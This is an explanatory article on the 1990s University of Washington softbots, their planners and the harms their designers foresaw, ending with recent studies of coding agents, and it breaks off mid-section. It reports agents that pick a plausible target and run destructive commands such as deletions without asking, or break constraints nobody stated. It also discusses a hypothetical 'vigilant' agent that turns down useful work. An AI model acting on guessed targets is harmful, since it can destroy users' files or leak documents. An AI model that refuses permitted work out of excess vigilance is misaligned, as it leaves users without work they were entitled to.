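# Unix and Internet softbots and the hazards of letting software agents run commands

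## What the Washington softbots were and how they worked

A softbot, short for software robot, is a program that pursues a goal by issuing commands to other software and reading the output. Researchers at the University of Washington in Seattle built a series of them from 1991 on. The first ran on Unix, an operating system whose users type commands to a program called the shell. For example, `ls` lists the files in a directory, `mv` moves or renames a file, and `rm` deletes one. A user stated the result they wanted, and the softbot worked out which commands would achieve it and ran them. Its designers saw that such a program could do damage while following its instructions, and by 1994 they were writing about how to prevent that.

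Oren Etzioni started the project in the autumn of 1991, a few months after he arrived in Seattle with a new doctorate from Carnegie Mellon (Etzioni and Weld, 1994, *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*). He wrote the report on the first softbot with Neal Lesh and Richard Segal. Daniel Weld, a planning researcher on the same faculty, joined later, and so did Keith Golden, who worked on the softbot's later planners. Etzioni and Weld thank ten fellow "softboticists" in the 1994 article. The Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation paid for much of the work.

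The group called its first softbot Rodney. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal describe it in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, a report they began circulating in November 1992 and published in abridged form in 1994.

### Why Unix

Much AI research of the period used toy problems such as stacking blocks. Etzioni and his co-authors wanted a real setting, but a physical robot brings problems that have little to do with planning or learning, such as noisy sensors and the difficulty of representing liquids and shapes. A Unix account avoids these problems. It costs little to set up, and another laboratory can copy the software and repeat the experiment. Unlike a simulator, it is also a real environment, where other people log in, rename files and fill up disks outside the experimenter's control. The group also hoped to produce a program that working Unix users would want, which meant letting it act on files that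 people cared about.

Etzioni and colleagues expected readers to object that a shell script or a computer virus would count as a softbot under their definition. They responded by listing eight capabilities and said that a program is a softbot to the extent that it has them. A softbot pursues explicit goals, and it plans, executes and recovers from errors. It stores knowledge in a form that serves many tasks. It learns, runs continuously, handles natural language and cooperates with other agents, human or software. The eighth capability was mobility, which meant that a Unix softbot could log in to a remote machine, copy itself there and start running. They added that their own softbots had only a small part of these capabilities so far.

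### How a planner works

Every Washington softbot that ran Unix commands was built around a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to achieve a stated goal. The planner worked from operators, each a formal description of one command. An operator listed the command's preconditions, which had to hold before the command ran, and its effects, which were what the command changed or revealed.

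Suppose a user gives a softbot the goals of counting the words in `draft.tex`, a file in the directory `/papers`, and listing the files in the directory `/tex`. The preconditions of the group's operator for `wc`, the Unix word-counting command, include that the file is readable and that the softbot's current directory contains it. The operator's effect is to give the softbot the character, word and line counts. The operator for `ls` likewise requires the softbot to be in the directory it will list.

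The planner works backwards from what the user wants:

- It takes the word count first, finds that `wc` has the right effect, and adds `wc draft.tex` to the plan. The preconditions of `wc` now become goals in their own right.
- One of these, being in `/papers`, does not hold yet. The planner adds `cd /papers`, the command that changes directory, and records that this step is there to supply a condition that `wc` needs. The record is called a causal link.
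- It then handles the second goal in the same way, with `ls` and `cd /tex`.

The plan now has four steps, but some orderings would make it fail. If `cd /tex` ran between `cd /papers` and `wc`, the softbot would be in the wrong directory for the word count. The `wc` command would either fail or count the words in a different `draft.tex` in `/tex`. A step that could undo a linked condition is called a threat. The planner finds threats by comparing each step's effects with each causal link. It can remove this one by requiring `cd /tex` to run either before `cd /papers` or after `wc`. Similarly, `cd /papers` could put the softbot in the wrong directory for the listing, so the finished plan completes one job before starting the other. If no ordering removes a threat, the planner returns to an earlier choice and tries an alternative.

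Causal links can cover whole groups of files. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives the example of a goal that every file in a directory be readable by the user's group. The command `chmod g+r *` achieves this. If another step then moves a new file into the directory, that file may be unreadable, which would make the goal fail even though the original files are unchanged. The planner treats the move as a threat. It can put the move before the `chmod`, or add a goal that the new file be readable too.

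Causal links protect only the plan. The planner records a link only where one step needs something from another, so it detects no threat when a step would delete a file that no step depends on.

### Inside Rodney

Etzioni and colleagues sort Rodney's work into three broad kinds of task.

- Monitoring events: show on the user's screen any post on the "market" bulletin board that contains the word "bicycle".
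- Enforcing constraints: keep all the files in the directory of a jointly written paper readable by the group.
- Finding objects and changing them: at midnight, compress every file that is larger than 10 megabytes and that nobody has modified for more than a week.

Mail filtering, database searches and the detection of intruders were on the group's list of plans but not yet in the program.

The softbot's work was divided among four components. The goal manager accepted requests and called the planner as needed. The group built it as a separate layer because most planners of the time could not handle tasks that never end or events that start outside the program. A request in its language first identified the objects and then named the action to perform on them. If the request covered a set of files, the goal manager repeated the action for each file. To watch for an event, it kept a list and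 periodically called the planner to check the status of each item. A user could ask for an action to happen once, continuously, or until some other event occurred.

The report's fullest example is a print command. Rodney finds out who the current user is and which printer that person prefers. It sends the file to that printer, then starts several background tasks that notify the user if the printer jams or runs out of paper. They also notify the user when the job is done, and then the monitoring stops. Most of this is ordinary convenience, but it shows how much activity one short request could set off, including commands the user never saw.

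Rodney's planner adapted SNLP, an algorithm that McAllester and Rosenblitt published in 1991. The group simplified the search. The planner could not support a goal with an effect of a step already in the plan, and it always pursued one line of search until that line failed. The group also made a large addition by letting the planner run some steps before the plan was finished.

The model manager stored Rodney's operators and its beliefs about the state of the machine. A belief could be true, false or unknown, since no program could have complete, current information about a Unix network. The executor sent commands to the shell and interpreted the output. All of Rodney's direct contact with the outside went through the executor, so it was a natural place to block bad commands, but Etzioni and colleagues did not design it to do so and called it relatively straightforward.

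By the 1994 version, the group had encoded more than forty Unix commands as operators and was working on many more. Learning operators from experiments was still only a plan, so Rodney's planner could use only commands the group had already described, and it reasoned only about the effects in those descriptions. This severely limited Rodney's usefulness, but it also limited the ways Rodney could go wrong, although a missing or mistaken effect in an operator would mislead the planner every time it used that command.

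Before Rodney, an AI program called the UNIX Consultant, built at the University of California, Berkeley, answered beginners' Unix questions in ordinary English. In an example from Etzioni and colleagues, a user asked whether `rn` renames files. The Consultant replied that `rn` is for reading news, inferred that the user wanted to rename something, and supplied the right command, `mv`. It would not answer questions such as how to crash the system. It could not run Unix commands itself, so Etzioni and colleagues called it a natural-language interface and not a softbot. Users had to read its advice and type in the command, which gave them a chance to catch a wrong answer before it harmed a file, but Rodney ran commands without this step.

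### The Internet Softbot

Rodney's successor, the Internet Softbot, kept the same basic architecture but could do much more. Etzioni and Weld describe how it could move files between machines with `ftp`, log in to remote ones with `telnet` and send mail. It also gathered information from network services of the early 1990s, including `archie` and `gopher`, which helped people find files and documents, and `netfind`, which looked up people's e-mail addresses.

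The softbot's main advantage was that it could combine services that did not interact with one another. In one example, a user wants the e-mail address of the researcher David McAllester. The `netfind` operator has the precondition that the softbot supply the person's city or institution. If the softbot has neither, its planner adds a goal of finding the institution. The softbot then searches bibliographic databases for a technical report by McAllester, reads his institution off the report and passes it to `netfind`. In another example, a user wants all of a researcher's technical reports that are not already stored locally. The `ftp` program has no record of which reports the user already has, so the softbot determines this first and issues only the `ftp` commands it needs.

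When one approach failed, the planner tried another. For example, if it could not find a graduate student's telephone number, it looked for the student's office-mates and used their number. It relied on a sensible but sometimes false rule that people who share an office share a telephone.

The group also made it easier for people to give orders. Rodney's request language, with its nested brackets and logical terms, was built for programmers. The Internet Softbot offered forms that a user could fill in and submit by e-mail, from the Mosaic web browser or through a graphical window. It translated the entries into a logical formula, and the planner still worked only on that formula. The formula could contain "and", "or", "not" and "all", so a user could ask for every budget memo that did not contain the word "draft".

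Etzioni and Weld describe the softbot's planning algorithms as sound and complete. A sound planner returns only plans guaranteed to reach the goal under certain assumptions, and a complete planner finds a plan if one exists. Neither property limits the side effects of the commands in the plan.

### The later planners and the move to the web

The group replaced its planner more than once. While working with SOCRATES, the group first noticed how often a softbot repeats searches it has already done. SOCRATES had a limited way of recording that its information about something was complete. XII ("eXecution and Incomplete Information") extended those records and used them to carry out goals about all the files of some kind. Its successor, PUCCINI, which Golden presented in *Leap Before You Look* (1998), let the softbot run a command before establishing that the command would work, provided that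 it checked afterwards. Golden describes XII as an earlier version of PUCCINI and says that PUCCINI controlled the Internet Softbot.

By then much of the group's effort had shifted to the web. The first MetaCrawler paper on Etzioni's publication list is from 1995. MetaCrawler sent a user's query to several web search engines at once and merged the answers into one ranked list. For 1997, Etzioni's list has one paper on reasoning for planners and four on the web.

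One of those four is about ShopBot, a price-comparison program. In *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld (1997) gave it the home pages of online shops that sold software and music CDs. ShopBot looked for a search form at each shop, sent test queries for popular products and for several made-up ones, and learned from the replies how the shop laid out its product descriptions. It could then query more than a dozen shops and list the offers by price. The researchers capped the number of pages it could fetch while learning, to avoid overloading a shop's site.

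These tools were softbots in the group's broad sense, but each did one job. MetaCrawler and ShopBot sent queries and displayed results, which didn't require rearranging a user's files. The general-purpose agent, which had access to a shell and could do the most harm, remained a research system.

### Coding agents

General-purpose agents with a shell have since returned as coding agents. A coding agent runs a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, in a loop. The model issues shell commands and edits files, reads the results, and chooses what to do next. This is close to the original definition of a softbot, and it combines the UNIX Consultant's use of ordinary language with Rodney's ability to act. Rodney's planner chose commands by searching through preconditions and effects, and it recorded why each step was there. A coding agent needs no library of operators because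 the model writes each command as text. It can produce any command that resembles its training material, including ones that nobody has described formally. It also has no goal formula, so the user's request stays in English, along with whatever it leaves out. The model may write out a plan and its reasons before it acts, but its next command need not follow from them. A coding agent is far more flexible than a softbot with forty operators, but it lacks the explicit list of effects that a planner could check before a command ran.

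## The harms the designers expected

The softbot's designers believed that its ability to plan made it useful but was also its greatest danger. Users left the method to the softbot, so it could choose one they would have forbidden. In their 1994 article, Etzioni and Weld compare the softbot to a table saw, which helps a carpenter but can slice through a tendon. Their examples include deleted files, confidential memos and searches that use far too many resources.

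Nearly all of these examples are hypothetical. The Rodney report and the three articles on softbots that Etzioni and Weld wrote in 1994 and 1995 describe no accidents. This is only weak evidence that softbots were safe in practice. The Internet Softbot was a prototype, and *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995) reports that it rarely ran for more than a few days before it needed rebooting. Research articles also have little reason to mention a lost file. A safety system cannot explain the lack of reported accidents either, because in 1994 the designers called their safety ideas preliminary and had not yet implemented them.

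### Deleted files

The main example in Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) is a softbot that is told to bring disk use below 90 percent and does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files without first backing them up to tape. LaTeX is a typesetting system whose files contain the author's text, so deleting one can destroy months of writing. Weld and Etzioni also describe a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. The paper's title refers to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbids a robot to injure a human being.

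Both stories are hypothetical, although the disk-use order was close to the softbot's ordinary work. Etzioni and Weld say that by 1995 it had handled requests such as monitoring disk use and keeping the contents of an archive directory compressed.

The example also shows why a proof that a planner works is not enough to make it safe. Many plans may reach the same goal with different side effects. Suppose a disk is 94 percent full. A softbot could get below 90 percent in any of these ways:

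- compress old files;
- copy old files to tape and then delete them from the disk;
- delete files that a program can generate again;
- delete the only copy of a half-written thesis.

A sound planner may return any of these plans, because soundness guarantees only that the plan reaches the goal, and the goal specifies only the level of disk use. A complete planner can be worse, because it will find the plan that deletes the thesis if that is the only way to free enough space. Weld and Etzioni wanted the softbot to refuse the order in such a case.

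Users of Rodney could put some protection into the goal. The goal language had a hands-off constraint, which barred a plan from changing a given condition, and Etzioni and colleagues suggested using it to stop Rodney from deleting any files. This would save a user's thesis, but it would also stop the softbot from deleting unneeded files. The user would also have to foresee the danger when making the request. Weld and Etzioni instead proposed standing rules about harm that would apply to every request.

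### Private documents and personal data

Etzioni and Weld's longest example is an order to send the budget memos to "Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). There could be several Mitchells there, so the softbot looked them up and asked the user to choose if necessary. Without this check, the memos could go to the wrong Mitchell.

The memos may be confidential, so sending them is risky even if the softbot finds the right Mitchell. The softbot must choose how to send them, and Etzioni and Weld mention e-mail, fax and remote printing as options. Anyone who walks past a shared printer could read a confidential memo left on it. Etzioni and Weld write that the softbot must deliver such memos securely, but do not explain how it would recognise a confidential memo or decide that a method was secure.

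The goal formula printed in their article covers every file that is a memo, has the subject "budget" and does not contain the word "draft". It has no condition for confidentiality, so a memo about planned redundancies would be sent with the rest if its subject was "budget". As with the disk-use order, the softbot would have met its goal exactly. The damage may be even harder to undo than a deletion, which a backup can reverse, because recipients can't be made to forget what they have read.

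The 1995 article in the magazine *IEEE Expert* raises a different privacy problem. The group had earlier wanted softbots to copy themselves to other machines, but by 1995 Etzioni and Weld saw no reason for this because their softbot could already use remote services from its home machine. They also thought that moving might make it less able to keep the user's goals and preferences confidential. A program that copies itself to someone else's computer takes its instructions with it, and whoever controls that computer may be able to read them.

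The same article treats trust as an unsolved research problem. Etzioni and Weld write that "a powerful software agent is more dangerous than desirable" without some guarantee that it will respect its owner's interests. They were concerned that an agent might accidentally harm its owner while carrying out an explicit request. The article lists "softbot safety systems" among the field's most pressing challenges, but offers no new method and refers readers to the 1994 paper.

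Softbots could also harm people who had never used one. According to University of Washington Magazine's *UW computer scientists work to make computers smarter*, Etzioni worried that softbots could collect large amounts of data that people wanted to keep private. The magazine gives examples of data that computers already stored, such as which videos someone had rented and where they had bought petrol.

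Etzioni also gave the magazine a demonstration that shows how a softbot might do this. He gave Rodney a professor's name and asked for an office telephone number. Within a minute, Rodney found the person's university in a bibliographic database, then the e-mail address, then the number. Etzioni then asked whether it knew anyone in Maryland, and it returned the same person's details, which it had stored. The same steps of combining sources and storing the results would work on records more sensitive than a professor's office number.

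In another of the group's examples, a user could ask for a message when a colleague, Etzioni, logged in to some machine at the university. The softbot would look for machines on which he had an account and monitor them until he logged in. Etzioni and Weld present this as a convenience and do not discuss whether the person being watched might object.

### Wasted resources

A small omission in a request could create a lot of extra work for the softbot. If the user asked for the memos to go to Mitchell but left out CMU, the softbot might search the entire Internet for people called Mitchell. To prevent this, the softbot estimated how much work it would take to identify the person before it started. If the estimate was high, it asked the user for a workplace, city or field of interest.

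The request to watch for a login had the same problem. A user could name a particular machine, but might not know which one. Asking about "some machine" leaves the search almost unlimited, but if the user specifies some computer-science machine at the University of Washington, the softbot can do the searching within a manageable area. Etzioni and Weld say they found by experience that such limits struck a useful balance between endless questions and massive searches. They give no figures, but this is one of the few points in their discussion of harm that they base on running the program.

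Weld and Etzioni also considered a general rule against waste. A constraint called min-consume would require the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but they could not find an efficient way to enforce it. A planner can test a rule such as "never delete a file that has no backup" by examining one plan, whereas to confirm that a plan uses the least possible disk space or network time, it may have to compare every plan that reaches the goal. Weld and Etzioni left the problem open and hoped to learn from earlier work on managing resources in planning.

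A fixed cap, like the later one on ShopBot's page fetches, is much easier to enforce. It stops the worst waste, but an agent can stay under it and still use far more than it needs, or reach it just before finishing useful work.

Web robots were already wasting server resources. A web robot is a program that retrieves a page, follows its links and repeats the process on the pages it finds. Martijn Koster, a software engineer who ran a web server for the company NEXOR, describes one that visited his site in the week he wrote *Robots in the Web* (Koster, 1995). His server had run without problems for weeks, but it crashed after the robot made 170 consecutive retrievals. When he simulated 20 retrievals at once, the machine slowed to a crawl within minutes. In earlier incidents, robots had doubled the load on some servers.

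Bad programming often made the load worse. Some robots kept no record of the pages they had visited and fetched them again. Others got stuck in what Koster calls "black holes", where a script produces a page that links to another page one level down, and so on without end. A robot that follows every link will never finish, even though each step is correct.

Robots could also change things on the sites they visited. GNU's *Introduction to RES*, part of the manual for the download program `wget`, reprints an account of problems from 1993 and 1994, when robots overloaded servers and some reached scripts with side effects, such as voting. A program meant only to read pages could therefore cast a vote by following a link.

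In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) had already advised people who built these programs to consider first whether they needed a robot at all, since they might be able to use data that another robot had collected. Anyone who went ahead should test the robot on local servers, name it and include an e-mail address so that server operators could complain. The robot should keep track of where it had been and run slowly. Koster considered one document a minute much better than one a second, and one every five minutes better still.

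Much of Koster's advice concerns supervision. Owners should keep detailed logs, be able to suspend the robot, and not start it just before going on holiday. They should also stay logged in so that other people can reach them. This supervision conflicts with one of the main attractions of an agent, that the user can do something else while it works.

*A Standard for Robot Exclusion*, which Koster drew up, also gave server operators a way to list the parts of a site that robots should avoid, in a file published on the site. The standard was voluntary and unenforced, but it still seems to have helped. By 1995 Koster was reporting fewer recent incidents and giving the standard much of the credit.

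Koster remained opposed to giving robots to ordinary users. Some people would use them carelessly, and once a program was on many machines, its author could no longer be sure of correcting its faults. He compared such a robot to a customer who looks for a book by walking into every shop in the area instead of checking the Yellow Pages and visiting a few bookshops. The Internet Softbot was better in this respect because it had descriptions of what each service could provide, so it had less need to search blindly. But even a well-informed agent can overload a popular service if enough people run one.

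Coding agents can create the same kind of load when they fetch pages or query remote services. Each turn of their loop also uses a language model, a running cost that softbots did not have and that the user or their employer usually pays. An agent that keeps retrying a command that cannot succeed adds to the bill until something stops it.

### Safe, tidy, thrifty and vigilant

Etzioni and Weld wanted the softbot's safety mechanism to ensure four qualities:

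- **Safe:** the softbot should refuse to make destructive changes.
- **Tidy:** it should leave things as close as possible to how it found them, for example by compressing files again after searching them.
- **Thrifty:** it should limit its use of valuable resources.
- **Vigilant:** it should block actions by people that have unintended consequences.

Weld and Etzioni thought that only safety should override a direct order. If the softbot could carry out an order only by leaving a file uncompressed, they wanted it to obey. They expected orders to conflict with tidiness only rarely, because most commands can be reversed. In the cases they investigated, an agent could easily recompress old mail files after searching them for a message. They had not yet implemented their ideas, so they may have worked out these cases on paper. But no command can recover a deleted file that has no backup, so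 the softbot has to avoid deleting one by mistake.

None of the four qualities covers privacy. Weld and Etzioni's rules could protect it in part, and one of their example rules forbids an agent to make a user's protected files readable. But e-mailing a copy of a protected file leaves the original's permissions unchanged, so this rule would not prevent the leak in the memo example. Preventing it would require another rule about who may receive which documents.

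Vigilance was the hardest quality to define. Computers already had simple versions of it, such as a message asking whether users really want to delete all their files. Weld and Etzioni considered extending the rules to other people's actions, so that the softbot would try to stop a user called Sam from breaking them and would clean up after him. But the softbot had no record of what Sam was trying to achieve, so it might undo something he had done on purpose. It might also start tidying while he was still working. Weld and Etzioni suspected that users would find this extremely annoying. They also saw that a vigilant agent might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it might prevent.

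## Turning a vague request into a goal

Before the Internet Softbot could plan anything, it had to turn the user's completed request form into a logical formula.

For the order to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU, Etzioni and Weld print a formula that amounts to this:

Person 341 must receive every file that is a memo, has the subject "budget", and does not contain "draft".

The formula uses "all" to cover every matching file and "not" to exclude the drafts. Other requests used "some", as in "tell me when Etzioni logs in to some machine", and any one matching object satisfied them.

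The formula refers to Mitchell as "Person 341," one particular person in the softbot's records, so the softbot had to establish who Mitchell was before it could complete the translation. It did this by running commands, which means a request could set off network activity before the softbot had a goal to plan for.

The softbot therefore first interpreted the user's request as a formula, and the planner then worked out how to satisfy it. The planner's guarantee covered only the second step. If the formula contained the wrong Mitchell, a plan that delivered the memos to him would still be sound.

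In their 1995 article, Etzioni and Weld say that delegating is useful only if stating a goal takes less effort than doing the job. They say this requires a goal language that can express common requests, a convenient way to enter them, and a dialogue in which the user and softbot refine the request together. A human assistant might point out, for example, that delivery by nine would cost much less than delivery by eight. The softbot had only limited support for such a dialogue, and the group was designing a new interface that would let it ask questions while it kept working.

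### Working out which Mitchell

Etzioni and Weld wanted the softbot to be "charitable", meaning that it should treat a request as a clue to what the user wanted rather than as a complete and correct specification. They made an exception for dangerous or unethical requests, which the softbot might need to alter or refuse. Users of a charitable softbot don't have to spell everything out, but the softbot may fill the gaps wrongly.

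One simple policy would be to ask for more detail whenever the user gave only a surname. Etzioni and Weld rejected this because a surname such as Satyanarayanan may already identify one person, and the question would only annoy the user. The softbot instead checked whether the description was ambiguous:

1. It looked in its own records for people called Mitchell at CMU. Suppose it found one.
2. It did not conclude that he was the only one. Many databases treat anything missing from their records as false, but the softbot's records of people on the Internet were bound to be incomplete.
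3. It ran `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, a command that asks a remote machine about its users, and stored the names that came back.
4. It also recorded that its list of Mitchells at CMU was now complete, an example of local closed-world knowledge.
5. If the list had one name, the softbot used it. If several remained, it asked the user to choose.

The planner worked out the delivery only after that, by finding Mitchell's e-mail address and choosing a format. If a memo contained figures, for instance, a ready-to-print PostScript file would suit him better than the LaTeX source.

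A human assistant might have worked out from context which Mitchell the user meant, perhaps by noticing that one of them had just sent the user a message. Etzioni and Weld thought the softbot could make such inferences in principle, but they had not programmed it to do so. It therefore had to ask the user more often, though it also had fewer chances to guess wrong.

### When to ask

Etzioni and Weld also wanted the softbot to be "balanced", meaning that it should weigh the effort of finding information on its own against the nuisance of questioning the user. It therefore estimated the work involved before looking for Mitchell, then searched if the estimate was low and asked for more detail if it was high.

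The user's phrasing also affected how much searching a request needed. Etzioni and Weld call a request to watch for a login on one named machine a ground goal. If the user asks about "some machine", the goal is existential. Limiting the search to computer-science machines at the University of Washington makes it a constrained goal, the kind they preferred.

Reading a request as "some object that fits the description" suits certain requests better than others. If a user wants to print on any free printer in the building, the softbot can use the first one it finds. But a user who writes "Mitchell" means one particular person, so the softbot looked for a unique person before it built the delivery goal. An order to delete "the old backup" needs the same treatment, because a program that deletes the first old backup it finds may destroy the wrong one.

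### Adding the cost of a wrong guess

The softbot's rule compares the effort of a search with the burden of asking the user, but ignores the consequences of acting on a wrong answer. An easy search can produce a wrong answer even when it finds only one match. The user may have misremembered where Mitchell works, or the right Mitchell may have no account on the machine that `finger` queried.

Let *p* be the chance that the softbot's best candidate is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong candidate, and *q* the burden of asking the user a question. If *p* × *L* is greater than *q* once the search is over, the softbot should ask, assuming that the user will answer correctly.

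Suppose that a question costs the user one minute. Sending a public report to the wrong person costs four minutes, enough for an apology and a second e-mail. Sending a confidential memo to the wrong person costs the equivalent of 600 minutes. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that a single match is wrong, and that where there are two matches the likelier one has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. With these invented figures, the two rules compare as follows:

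| Document and matches found | Expected cost of guessing | Softbot's rule | Rule with the cost of error |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Public report, two matches | 0.4 minutes | Ask | Send |
| Public report, one match | 0.2 minutes | Send | Send |
| Confidential memo, two matches | 60 minutes | Ask | Ask |
| Confidential memo, one match | 30 minutes | Send | Ask |

With the added penalty, the softbot no longer asks an unnecessary question about the public report, but it does ask about the memo. Asking about the report is worthwhile only if the chance of error exceeds 25 percent, while a chance of one in 600 is enough for the memo.

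The softbot had no way to estimate either *p* or *L*. The designers could still have approximated the calculation roughly by giving each command a fixed penalty for error, low for listing files and high for deleting them or sending them to someone. The softbot would then have confirmed a sole match before an irreversible step, but it would also have asked more questions.

### Agents versus direct manipulation

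Other researchers doubted that users should delegate such choices at all. The main alternative was direct manipulation, in which users see objects on the screen and click or drag them. Each action is small and reversible, and its effect appears at once. For example, a user picks a recipient from a list and so chooses which Mitchell to write to.

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland was the best-known defender of direct manipulation. He debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who argued for agents, at two conferences in 1997, and Shneiderman and Maes (1997) published excerpts in the magazine *interactions*. According to a press release from one of the conferences, CHI 97 (1997), supporters of direct manipulation argued that it had solved difficult interface problems for two decades and that its techniques were still in their infancy. They also argued that most people wanted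 control and a sense of accomplishment, and that an autonomous agent was less able to provide these.

Supporters of agents replied that this control took too much work. One complained in a 1994 statement, reproduced by Elon University, that direct manipulation makes users start every task and monitor every event, and that untrained users would not cope with future networks this way. Etzioni and Weld accepted that direct manipulation was handy for simple jobs such as printing a file, but thought it could not scale to searching huge networks. They quoted the computer scientist Alan Kay, who wanted people to "indirectly manage agents, not directly manipulate objects". They also quoted Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the Media Laboratory, who did not want to manage his computer files or make his own bed and was ready to leave both to agents he trusted.

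This is a good answer for search, since nobody can look through millions of items by hand. It is weaker for deleting files or sending memos, where a user can often check the choice in seconds and a mistake may be permanent. Negroponte's argument also depends on trust, which Etzioni and Weld regarded as an unsolved problem.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who wrote about design, expected the main difficulties with agents to be "social, not technical" (*How Might People Interact with Agents*, 1994). The word "agent" suggested automatons that worked unsupervised on tasks meant to benefit people but not necessarily to their liking. Even if the softbot got better at finding Mitchell, a user could still dislike what it did next.

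The argument was still going in 1999, when Etzioni and Shneiderman both took part in a panel at the World Wide Web conference (Sánchez, Etzioni and colleagues, 1999, *Agents vs. direct manipulation*). Eric Horvitz proposed combining the two approaches and used Lookout, a system for scheduling meetings, as his example. The softbot's forms already combined the two in a modest way, since users filled in visible fields and left the rest to the planner.

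### When coding agents ask and when they guess

Without a form or a goal formula, a coding agent can start running commands before it has settled what the request refers to. Several studies have tested whether agents notice missing information and ask for it.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*) tested agents on 500 reports of real faults in Python projects. The language model GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each report. The agents tried to fix each fault in three settings: with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions.

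Asking questions improved results by up to 74 percent over the summary alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 performed 89 percent as well as it did with the full report. But the agents in this experiment were required to ask, because they almost never did so without such an instruction.

A second experiment gave agents either the full report or the summary and let them decide whether to ask questions. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44 percent of the vague summaries. When the prompt called questions critical to success, that share fell to 18 percent, and the model asked needlessly about only 3 percent of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly everything when encouraged, whether or not the report was complete. A prompt can make an agent ask more without making it better at telling when a question is needed.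 This also limits what tests such as *ClarEval* (2026) can show, because the prompt tells the agent to ask about unclear instructions and not to guess.

The Claude Sonnet models came close to the softbot's approach by exploring the code first and then asking about what they could not find there. When the researchers required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from about four per task as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. The simulated user was probably more patient than a real one, and the summaries left out more technical detail than vague reports usually do, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

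#### Asking about danger

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the missing term in the softbot's rule. They wrote 69 operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches of a code repository or rolling back a release, and worded each one 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared or production system. The agents did not have to confirm their actions.

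Vague targets caused the most trouble. An instruction might refer to "the old one" when several objects fitted, which is the Mitchell problem again. When the instruction named the target fully, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 percent of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest targets, this fell to 8.6 percent. The softbot would have asked the user to choose, but these agents often picked a plausible candidate and carried on.

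The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the possible damage made almost no difference to whether they acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 percent when it would spread. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent an obvious question to ask the user, while a dangerous setting signals a risk without pointing to any missing fact. The test of danger was fairly weak because it had only two levels and relied on wording alone. Two of the three models were also small, and larger models may respond more to risk.

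How often agents asked depended on both the model and the harness, the program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. In the same harness, DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38.3 percent. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5 percent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action.

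A larger experiment had similar results. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and four harnesses on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. In some runs, they made the task's goal, context or constraints ambiguous or removed them. With full information, agents finished the task and obeyed its constraints in 76.5 percent of runs. Without the constraints, agents finished about as often, but no run both finished the task and obeyed the original constraints.

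The agents were marked down for breaking rules that nobody had told them, but they could have asked what they were allowed to do and rarely did. Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, so they used the same agents' results with full information to estimate how much answers would have helped. They estimated that answers would have raised success by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the constraints were missing. An agent has a practical reason to stop and ask when it lacks a goal, but it can finish the job without knowing the constraints, and the user may learn of the problem only afterwards.

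#### The burden of questions

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that asking more questions is not always better. It tested six models on 341 requests for games, small apps and websites. The requests averaged 13 tokens, about a short sentence, but each stood for about 193 separate requirements. The models questioned simulated users for up to 20 rounds and then wrote out the requirements.

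GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the most accurate requirements, but it had the smallest share of questions that drew out anything new. It stopped after two or three rounds when users answered precisely, but typically continued for 14 or 15 when they were vague, by which point real users might well have given up. Only 8 percent of its questions to vague users established a requirement. The simulated users also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have given it an advantage.

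Chen and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Sol write the software in Codex from three different starting points. The scores come from the separate tests for each kind of software, so they are comparable only within a row:

| Software | Original request | Requirements written without asking | Requirements written after asking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small apps | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
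| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Writing out the requirements helped even when the model asked no questions. The softbot similarly translated a request into a formula, which gave it an explicit goal before it began planning. A written list also lets the user make corrections before the agent acts, though it cannot supply a fact that only the user has.

Training may improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked a question in response to 85.6 percent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether a question was needed in 83.95 percent of all cases. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports training based on which missing details most affect whether a software task succeeds. That is closer to weighing the consequences of a guess, but task success alone is a poor measure of *L*, because deleting the wrong database and leaving a button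 the wrong colour both count as failures.

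## Describing shell commands to a planner

Once the softbot had a goal formula, its planner needed to know what each Unix command would do. Etzioni and colleagues described the commands by hand, one operator per command, in a language called UWL. They knew of richer logics for describing knowledge and belief, but nobody had yet built a working planner on them, so they settled for a less expressive language that a planner could use.

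In UWL, as in Rodney's beliefs, a statement can be true, false or unknown. If the softbot's starting records do not include whether `draft.tex` is readable, its readability is unknown until a step in the plan determines it.

UWL also separates two kinds of effect. A `cause` effect changes something on the machine, as when `mv` renames a file. An `observe` effect, such as `pwd` printing the current directory, changes only the softbot's information.

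### The operator for `wc`

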